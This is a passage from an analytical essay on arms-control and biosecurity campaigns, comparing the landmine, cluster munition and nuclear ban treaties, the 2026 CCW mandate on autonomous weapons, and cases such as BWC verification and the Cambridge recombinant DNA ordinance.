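The treaties of 1987 and 1991 cut the number of weapons, which Reagan had said he wanted instead of a freeze and the campaign wanted as its next step after one, so the cuts could be credited to either. The treaties also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Wittner replies that Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and took ideas from them, and he quotes Gorbachev acknowledging a debt to antiwar organisations. If so, the campaign influenced Washington partly through Gorbachev, but a Soviet leader had reasons to flatter Western peace groups. The campaign probably softened Reagan's language and made it harder for him to let the talks drift. The evidence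 that it produced the treaties is much weaker. Wittner overstates the result when he writes that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, because the United States was still putting new Trident II missiles on its submarines.

The campaign came closest to its original demand on nuclear testing. In 1985 it decided to ask Congress to cut off money for weapons development, and after years of lobbying both chambers voted to stop funding nuclear tests. The resulting provision, in a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush signed in 1992, halted American tests for nine months and tightly restricted them afterwards. The demand was narrower than a freeze, but Congress could meet it with a binding law, whereas it could not make a treaty with Moscow.

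### Landmines

The campaign against landmines faced a different kind of veto. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which demanded a complete ban on mines that explode when a person steps on them. The obvious forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members have more recently spent over a decade discussing autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban.

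Governments began revising their rules on mines in 1995, and in May 1996 they adopted a protocol that still let armies use mines. Mines had to be detectable, and those outside fenced and marked areas had to self-destruct after a time. Governments could postpone some of these duties for nine years. The campaign had won attention and its members had lobbied at the sessions, but the protocol fell far short of a ban.

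The sessions were still useful because campaigners learned which governments would support a ban, and those governments began to meet separately. In October 1996 Canada hosted them in Ottawa. At the end of the conference its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting every government to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. No international body had voted for this mandate, which fixed the substance (a ban), the legal form (a treaty) and the deadline (14 months).

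The rules of the process protected that mandate. To take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, governments first had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban. The conference could then decide by a two-thirds vote. The campaign had a consultation seat, so its representatives could speak but not vote. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay for some of the obligations. Under a consensus rule it could have held out for both, but the other delegations refused and the United States did not sign.

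The Ottawa Treaty requires members to stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines immediately, to destroy their stocks within four years, and to clear mined land within ten, according to the campaign's yearly report, Landmine Monitor (2025). The newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed in the first two days and that the treaty came into force in 1999. Opponents could not veto it, but they could stay out, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all did.

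Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty reached 166 in 2025 and has since fallen. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. The five governments cited the threat from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

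Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty rather than withdrawing from it. Under the treaty, a state that is at war when its six-month notice period for withdrawal ends must remain a member until the war is over. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and later kill civilians, much as landmines do. The campaign against them followed the landmine campaign closely. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, describes the landmine treaty as the inspiration for the treaty on cluster munitions.

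By 2006 a group of governments wanted the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to negotiate rules on cluster munitions. The United States, Britain, Russia and others would not agree, and at a conference that November the members agreed only to further discussion. Norway immediately invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments committed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm" to civilians.

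That phrase left open which munitions would be banned. Several governments joined the talks and argued that their own munitions caused acceptable harm. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, pressed for a ban without exceptions for particular models. At the final conference in Dublin in May 2008, 107 governments agreed on a broad ban. It exempts only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions that meet several technical conditions, including the ability to detect a single target. The mandate had committed the talks to a binding prohibition, but the campaign still had to fight over what the prohibition would cover.

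Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, opposed a negotiating mandate in 2006, and went to Dublin hoping to keep two types. During the conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up both. Britain would probably have vetoed a ban in the old forum, but in the new one, refusing would have meant staying out of a treaty that most of its European allies were about to join. In exchange, the campaign accepted a concession to those alliances that lets treaty members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapons.

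In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, proposed a weaker protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 governments objected that this would legitimise the newer ones, and the proposal failed for lack of consensus. Campaigners had left this forum because of its consensus rule, but the same rule later helped them defend their treaty.

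The Convention on Cluster Munitions came into force in 2010, and by the end of 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave. In *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, Yusupov (2026) reports threats of new procurement of the weapons, and Fruet (2026) records that members met in Laos in the autumn. American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left Laos with more unexploded submunitions than any other country.

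### The nuclear weapons ban

The campaign for a nuclear ban started in a worse position. The countries that would have to give up the weapons were among the most powerful in the world. The usual forum for such treaties, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus and had not produced one since 1996. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, and a group of governments without nuclear weapons decided to seek a ban even if the nuclear-armed states stayed away. They got it through a series of procedural wins.

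| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 to December 2014 | Conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons | No negotiation, but Austria ended the last one with a pledge to work for new law |
| August 2016 | UN working group in Geneva | Recommended negotiations, by 68 votes to 22 with 13 abstentions |
| October and December 2016 | UN General Assembly, first in committee and then in full session | Mandate to negotiate a binding prohibition in 2017, by 123 to 38 and then 113 to 35 |
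| July 2017 | UN negotiating conference in New York | Treaty adopted, 122 to 1 |

On the ladder of asks, the conferences of 2013 and 2014 were requests for attention only, but their subject mattered. Diplomats usually discuss nuclear weapons in terms of security and deterrence, on which the nuclear-armed states have the most expertise. The conferences were about what an explosion does to a city, on which doctors, relief agencies and survivors were the experts. Governments without nuclear weapons had good reason to listen to them.

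The working group needed only a majority to pass its report. Its chairman hoped the report would pass without a vote, but Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, insisted on one. The vote gave supporters a recorded majority to take to the General Assembly. Before the Assembly's committee voted in October, the United States urged its NATO allies to oppose the mandate. The United States judged the procedural request by the treaty likely to follow, much as Swedish local politicians did with agenda slots.

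The Assembly's decision instructed the conference to negotiate a prohibition, which settled the central question before the delegates met. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as did nearly all their allies. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against. The opponents' absence made agreement much easier, but it also meant that the treaty did not directly restrict any existing warhead. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

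Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that they rejected nuclear deterrence and called on all other states to join. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The members adopted these decisions by consensus, which is much easier to reach among governments that have already accepted the ban.

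### What a change of forum requires

In all three treaty campaigns, the substantive demand stayed fixed while the procedural asks changed. Campaigners asked for talks whose stated purpose was a ban, and they judged each forum by whether it could deliver one. This made it easier to see when to leave a forum. A campaign that had asked the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons only to "address" landmines could have called the 1996 protocol a success, even though it fell short of a ban.

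Campaigners can't move treaty talks to a new forum by themselves, because only governments can negotiate a treaty. Canada and Norway paid for conferences, invited delegations and accepted that their allies would be annoyed. Austria, Mexico and others did the same for the nuclear ban, and also had to win votes at the United Nations. Failure in the old forum helped to justify the move, because a government could tell its allies in 1996 or 2006 that it had tried the normal channel first.

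Moving a treaty to a new forum must also remove the veto over its entry into force, as the ban on nuclear test explosions shows. The Conference on Disarmament drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but in 1996 India blocked consensus on the text. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, and any one of them can block it. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications from any states, and it entered into force 15 months after the first signatures.

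The 44-state condition existed because a test ban would be of limited use without the countries that might test. Campaigners who drop such a condition get a treaty quickly, but they can no longer delay its entry into force until the most important states join. Many countries that owned or used landmines or cluster munitions joined the treaties banning them anyway, but no country with nuclear weapons joined the treaty banning those.

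### Do the treaties bind only the willing?

The main objection to these treaties is that they bind governments that had little use for the weapons and leave out those that use them.

| Treaty | Members in late 2026 | Notable states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Myanmar |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Ukraine |
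| Nuclear weapons (2017) | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every member of NATO |

Current wars support the objection. Landmine Monitor found that Russia and Myanmar, both outside the treaty, had used landmines extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, compared with 6,270 in 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to the civil war in Myanmar and to Syria. The recent withdrawals also support the objection, since five governments left the treaty when they came to believe that they might need the weapon.

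But two of those governments, Finland and Poland, also provide the best evidence against the objection. Each destroyed about a million mines while it was a member, finishing in 2015 and 2016. Both border Russia and had kept the mines in case of invasion. Within ten years they wanted the option of using mines again. If the treaty had bound only governments with no use for mines, these two would not have destroyed stocks they later wanted to replace. Britain's reversal on cluster munitions is similar evidence.

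Supporters of the treaties reply that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so that even governments outside the treaty find it more embarrassing to use and companies find it less attractive to make. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the landmine treaty with a fall in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Several large producers never joined, so trade between countries would hardly have nearly stopped if only members had changed their behaviour. Non-members also avoided openly opposing the ban for years. According to Landmine Monitor (2024), no country voted against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty until Russia did in 2023.

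Some of this restraint is older than the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before governments signed the ban. Both decisions may have come from the same change in opinion, which the campaign helped to produce. The restraint was also easier to abandon than a treaty obligation. The United States began sending the mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and because it had never joined the treaty, it didn't have to withdraw or give six months' notice first.

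The American manufacturer Textron is a clearer example of pressure on a country outside the cluster munitions treaty. It stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made sales difficult. The American government had not banned them, and in 2017 it relaxed its plan to phase out the least reliable types. In 2023 it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Stigma helped end Textron's production when the company had few customers for the weapons, but it did not stop the government from supplying them to an ally it thought might lose a war.

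There is little evidence yet that the nuclear ban has affected non-members. Yusupov reports that nuclear-armed states are increasing spending on their arsenals. Supporters point to a November 2022 statement by the leaders of the G20 countries, several of them nuclear-armed, that called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier. But Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine throughout that year, which gave the other leaders enough reason to object without the treaty. ICAN also cites banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but governments pay for these weapons and the companies have not lacked contracts.

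The weapons themselves probably explain much of the difference. Many armies could replace landmines with other defences, despite some drawbacks, and their governments did not have to rethink national defence as a whole. Nuclear-armed states regard their warheads as the final guarantee of their survival. Each campaign combined a fixed demand with a friendlier forum and won a treaty, but the treaties had the most effect where governments could do without the weapon.

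## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks and the fight over a mandate

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after its consensus rule blocked them. The campaign against autonomous weapons has worked inside the same convention since 2013, and each of the 128 member states can still veto any decision. In November 2026 the members agreed to draft a document on these weapons without deciding whether it would be binding.

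In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), government experts provisionally accepted a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target would count. The experts' final report, from September 2026, excludes weapons if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment of the strike.

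### The treaty and the mandate

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2013, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and would require governments to keep human control over the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants similar rules, with bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

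The coalition also has a procedural ask, a mandate to negotiate that treaty. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the coalition wanted a strict one-year deadline. It said states should reject a mandate that aimed at less than a protocol (a binding treaty attached to the Convention) or left the outcome unspecified. Even the mandate it wanted would have left most of the substance open, because governments would still have had to agree on which weapons to ban.

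### From discussing to drafting

The Convention's members have slowly widened the experts' task. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives the wording of the 2013 decision. CCW's *Final report* (2017) cites the 2016 decision, and CCW's *Final report* (2025) cites the 2023 decision.

| Year | What the members decided |
|---|---|
| 2013 | To hold an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
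| 2016 | To set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members |
| 2021 | To have the Group consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | To have it formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | To have it "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", by 2028 |

In 2019 the members also adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law on how armed forces may fight) applies to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The experts' report of September 2026 repeats the point about accountability almost unchanged.

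Supporters of a treaty opened a parallel route in New York. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4. A second resolution, passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, led to consultations in May 2025. The consultations had no power to draft anything, but they gave many diplomats their first chance to take part, because more than 60 UN member states are outside the Convention. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva group, welcomed the newcomers in a briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

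Support for negotiations grew in Geneva while the procedure got worse. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), which monitors disarmament talks, 42 states issued a joint statement calling the experts' draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Sharing4Good, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the Convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from that text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Yet the members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

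The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN (2026) meeting transcript. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the report. Governments should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. These measures resemble the duties of human control that the campaign wants, but the report presents them as ways to comply with existing law. The ICRC complained that the experts had not agreed on any bans. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make the final text.

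### Rival proposals for November 2026

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. It had three proposals to consider.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
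| Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued in its working paper that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because the American timetable would have produced a first version two years after the seven countries' draft treaty. A treaty would then have needed ratifications, but the landmine treaty showed that these need not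 take long.

The seven countries answered that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations. Their opponents could reply that the disagreements included the basic question of whether any ban was needed.

### The dispute over who may speak

The conference almost failed to reach any of these proposals. Observers may attend and speak at the Convention's meetings. They include states that have not joined, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots therefore depend on the same arrangement as the European Union, which has been an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

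Russia wanted to restrict this arrangement. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes the conditions Russia set at two smaller meetings the week before. Observers could speak only in a single slot at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any member complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany, Britain, Panama and the United States also objected, although the United States sided with Russia on the weapons themselves.

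A dispute over speaking slots could stop a whole conference because conferences normally begin by adopting an agenda, rules of procedure and a timetable. Many international bodies can settle disagreements over these by majority vote, but the Convention's members take even procedural decisions by consensus, so Russia could withhold its agreement to the agenda until it got its way on observers. Both smaller meetings ended without an agreed agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda on 16 November.

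The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They dropped the preamble of their final declaration and did not carry out the formal review of the Convention they had met for. They negotiated the weapons mandate anyway, partly behind closed doors, and could adopt it because nobody objected at the end. For campaigners, the episode shows that a consultation seat is insecure under a consensus rule, since any member can use up time meant for the issue by reopening the question of whether observers may speak.

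### How "negotiate a protocol" became "elaborate an instrument"

By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted almost a hundred governments in favour of binding rules. Over the next two days, Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028 lost most of its content. Løvold (2026) follows the changes hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames the two countries throughout, but the final wording he reports matches other accounts.

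By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. The majority then gave way in steps, first to a plain protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

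At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

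The adopted mandate requires the Group to work by consensus on an instrument whose nature the members have left open. The Group must set out how the principles of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how governments can put them into practice, and consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the members' meeting of 10–12 November 2027, and the report is due at their 2028 meeting.

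### Progress or delay?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told reporters that the members had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). His foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reprints. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement", but she conceded in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

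The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", although it saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International thought the members had put the problem off for two more years.

Optimists can point to the change from a list of elements to a complete text, with a shorter deadline. Neither "elaborate" nor "instrument" rules out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding one. In 2002 the Convention's own members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol.

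But that protocol was the last one they adopted, and it mostly concerned clearing up after a war. Talks under the new mandate would have to produce limits on weapons that several members are developing, and those members can veto both the text and the recommendation on its legal form. So the loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate". The campaign wanted a mandate that settled the legal form and the purpose in advance, as the Ottawa and Oslo invitations had, but the new mandate leaves both open.

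Governments should have rejected this mandate under the coalition's own published test. Any of the states that wanted a treaty could have blocked it under the consensus rule, but none did. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, explained the reluctance in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026): "We cannot leave the table with empty hands". The old mandate was about to run out, and without a new one the Group would have had nothing to do.

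Accepting the mandate weakens the case for negotiating elsewhere. Canada and Norway could point to failed talks when they moved elsewhere, but governments that would rather not offend Washington can now say that the Geneva process deserves until 2028. The coalition shows few signs of co-optation. It still publicly demands a treaty, and it criticised the mandate within hours.

### 163 votes and the General Assembly

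On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution, with nine abstentions. It called on the Convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. In Geneva, one delegation's objections were enough to remove the word "negotiations" despite that vote.

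The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution also used the word "instrument" and left the legal form open. The count of 98 states is a better guide to that support. If all 98 belong to the Convention, they make up 77% of its members, which would be enough under a two-thirds rule.

The Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban in 2016. A group of willing governments could also draft a treaty outside the UN. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. As with those treaties, a government would need to host the process.

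In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan set out the main argument for staying. It held that rules would be effective only if countries with advanced technology took part, and that the rules need not be binding. A treaty without Russia, China, North Korea or the United States would restrain Japan but not its neighbours.

That is a real drawback, but staying in the Convention would not remove it. Protocols bind only the members that join them, and 111 of the 128 members had joined the one on blinding laser weapons by May 2026. Russia and the United States could therefore let the others negotiate a protocol and then decline to join. Their resistance suggests that they expect a treaty to put pressure even on governments outside it, as the landmine ban did. They may also not want to concede that existing law is inadequate. They would have the same reasons to resist a treaty negotiated in New York,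 but they could not veto it there.

### Weapons in use while the talks went on

The members adopted the blinding laser protocol in 1995, before any army had used such weapons in war. Campaigners hoped for the same with autonomous weapons, but that chance has largely passed. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the weapons as "already a reality". Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times. ABC News, more cautiously, reports activists' statements that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few instances, but not widely.

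These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because "AI-assisted" includes systems that suggest targets for a person to approve or that steer a drone towards a target its pilot has chosen. The experts' definition excludes many of these systems. A treaty using that definition could come in time to limit fully autonomous weapons but do little to restrict the uses of AI in targeting that Stop Killer Robots now also cites as a reason for urgency.

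The use of autonomous weapons in war can help or hurt the campaign. Armies that come to rely on a weapon will defend it. But use also produces victims, and that may help explain why the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' text rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year, though the approaching deadline alone could explain the rise. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). The successor to his group has 20 meeting days before it must report.

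## Case histories from biosecurity

The campaign on autonomous weapons is still seeking a mandate that names a binding treaty as its goal. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention adopted a similar mandate in 1994, but six and a half years of negotiation produced no treaty. Three other biosecurity campaigns got results faster. They took place mainly inside the United States, where a city council or a president could act without the consent of other governments. But two of them mostly won funding conditions, under which the government pays for research only if the laboratory follows certain rules. These conditions fall short of binding rules because a laboratory that uses only private money can ignore them.

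| Case | Main request | What officials granted | Binding rule? | Who could veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Legally binding verification | A negotiating mandate | No | Any member state |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts | A ban on the research in the city | Hearings, a temporary ban and a citizen review board | Yes, a local ordinance that allowed the work under conditions | A majority of the city council |
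| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | Curtailment and a deliberative process | Both, for about three years | No, only funding conditions | The president |
| Gene synthesis screening | Mandatory checks on DNA orders | Voluntary guidance, then funding conditions | In California, but not nationally | Congress and the president |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Suspicions about Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War added to the pressure for verification. Many governments and groups such as the Federation of American Scientists wanted it.

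In a technical study in 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible measures for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, from written declarations to on-site inspections. It concluded that some could be useful, especially in combination. In September 1994 the convention's members told a new group to draft proposals for inclusion, "as appropriate", in a legally binding instrument. This was a strong mandate on the ladder of asks because it named the legal form, although the words "as appropriate" gave reluctant governments a way out.

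The new group met 24 times from January 1995. In 2001 its Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text that would require governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said further drafting could not fix it. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

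A change of government explains part of this. President Clinton had publicly called for an inspection system in 1998, and George W. Bush took office six months before the rejection. But American officials and drug companies already had serious doubts under Clinton, and other governments disagreed about export controls and other issues. The election may have affected the timing and bluntness of the refusal more than the outcome.

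The remaining governments could have adopted the text without the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban had done four years earlier, but they had less reason to. A ban can stigmatise a weapon even in countries that do not join, whereas inspectors can visit only countries that let them in, and the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Moving to a new forum therefore suits a campaign for a prohibition better than one for verification.

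For the next twenty years the members mostly held annual meetings to discuss the Convention. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). A UN summary of its mandate refers to measures "including possible legally-binding measures", wording weaker than the 1994 instruction to draft. The group's chair is Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who defended accepting the weak mandate on autonomous weapons.

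*The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) describes modest progress at the group's February 2026 session, which produced a procedural report. The August session also ended with only a procedural report, but the draft of the group's final report had reached its seventh revision by the end of that month, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). The group has until the end of December 2026 to finish, and its last session runs from 7 to 11 December.

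The failure to win verification does not make the ban a failure. CBW Events (2026) observes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. The ban may be part of the reason, but so may the weapons' unpredictability, which makes them unattractive to many armies.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review board

In July 1974 eleven prominent biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying such genes could spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, a substantive demand, though voluntary and temporary. They also made two procedural asks, calling for an international conference and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical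 research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

Scientists respected the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most were biologists with an interest in using the technique. The organisers admitted a few lawyers and a group of journalists, but invited nobody to represent laboratory technicians or people living near laboratories, and kept biological weapons off the agenda. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, objected that the biologists developing the technique should not be the only people to regulate it.

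The participants agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. NIH issued guidelines based on this approach on 23 June 1976. Within two years, Berg's group had won everything it asked for. It was asking its own profession and the agency that funded it, and neither had much reason to refuse. The guidelines bound researchers with NIH money, but private companies could ignore them.

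On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the first of two public hearings on the same research. Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for genetic work at a higher level of containment, and Cambridge Day reports that members of Harvard's biology faculty were among those who raised concerns. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) describes overflowing audiences at both hearings. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the experiments. The council instead imposed a three-month moratorium and asked the city manager to appoint a review board.

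Some residents wanted supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to share the seats on the board. The city manager rejected this plan in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he expected antagonism between supporters and opponents. He appointed eight residents, among them a nun and a nurse. Harvard's biologists and their critics could testify but had no seats. According to *Testing ‘God’s Law’* in The Harvard Crimson, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under guidelines slightly stricter than NIH's.

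Vellucci then asked the council to extend the moratorium by 90 days and got 30, Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that included the board's recommendations. The vote was unanimous because Vellucci gave up his ban and voted for the ordinance.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* (1977) required each institution to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee, and train its laboratory staff. Each institution's own safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. The ordinance covered every institution in the city, whoever paid for the research. Congress debated several bills in 1977 that would have extended federal rules to private laboratories, but passed none. The local campaign therefore produced a binding rule, which the scientists'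 own process had not.

The moratorium was probably the main reason the board did not bury the issue. The disputed experiments could not start while the board was sitting, so delay hurt the universities more than their critics. The universities therefore had good reason to help the board finish, and *From Controversy to Cure* describes how the biologist Phillip Sharp hosted its members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to explain the planned work. In most consultations the disputed activity continues, so delay hurts the campaigners.

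No accident, pandemic or change of government preceded the ordinance, which makes it easier to credit the campaign for it. But the opponents had an unusual ally in Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years on other matters. They also failed to win their main demand, since the research went ahead.

The procedural gain has outlasted the controversy. Under the City of Cambridge's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), a successor to the biohazards committee still oversees this research, and the city manager appoints at least three of its members. Neighbouring Waltham passed a similar ordinance. The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* reports that Somerville proposed a stricter one, which would have forbidden some experiments that Cambridge allowed.

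### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

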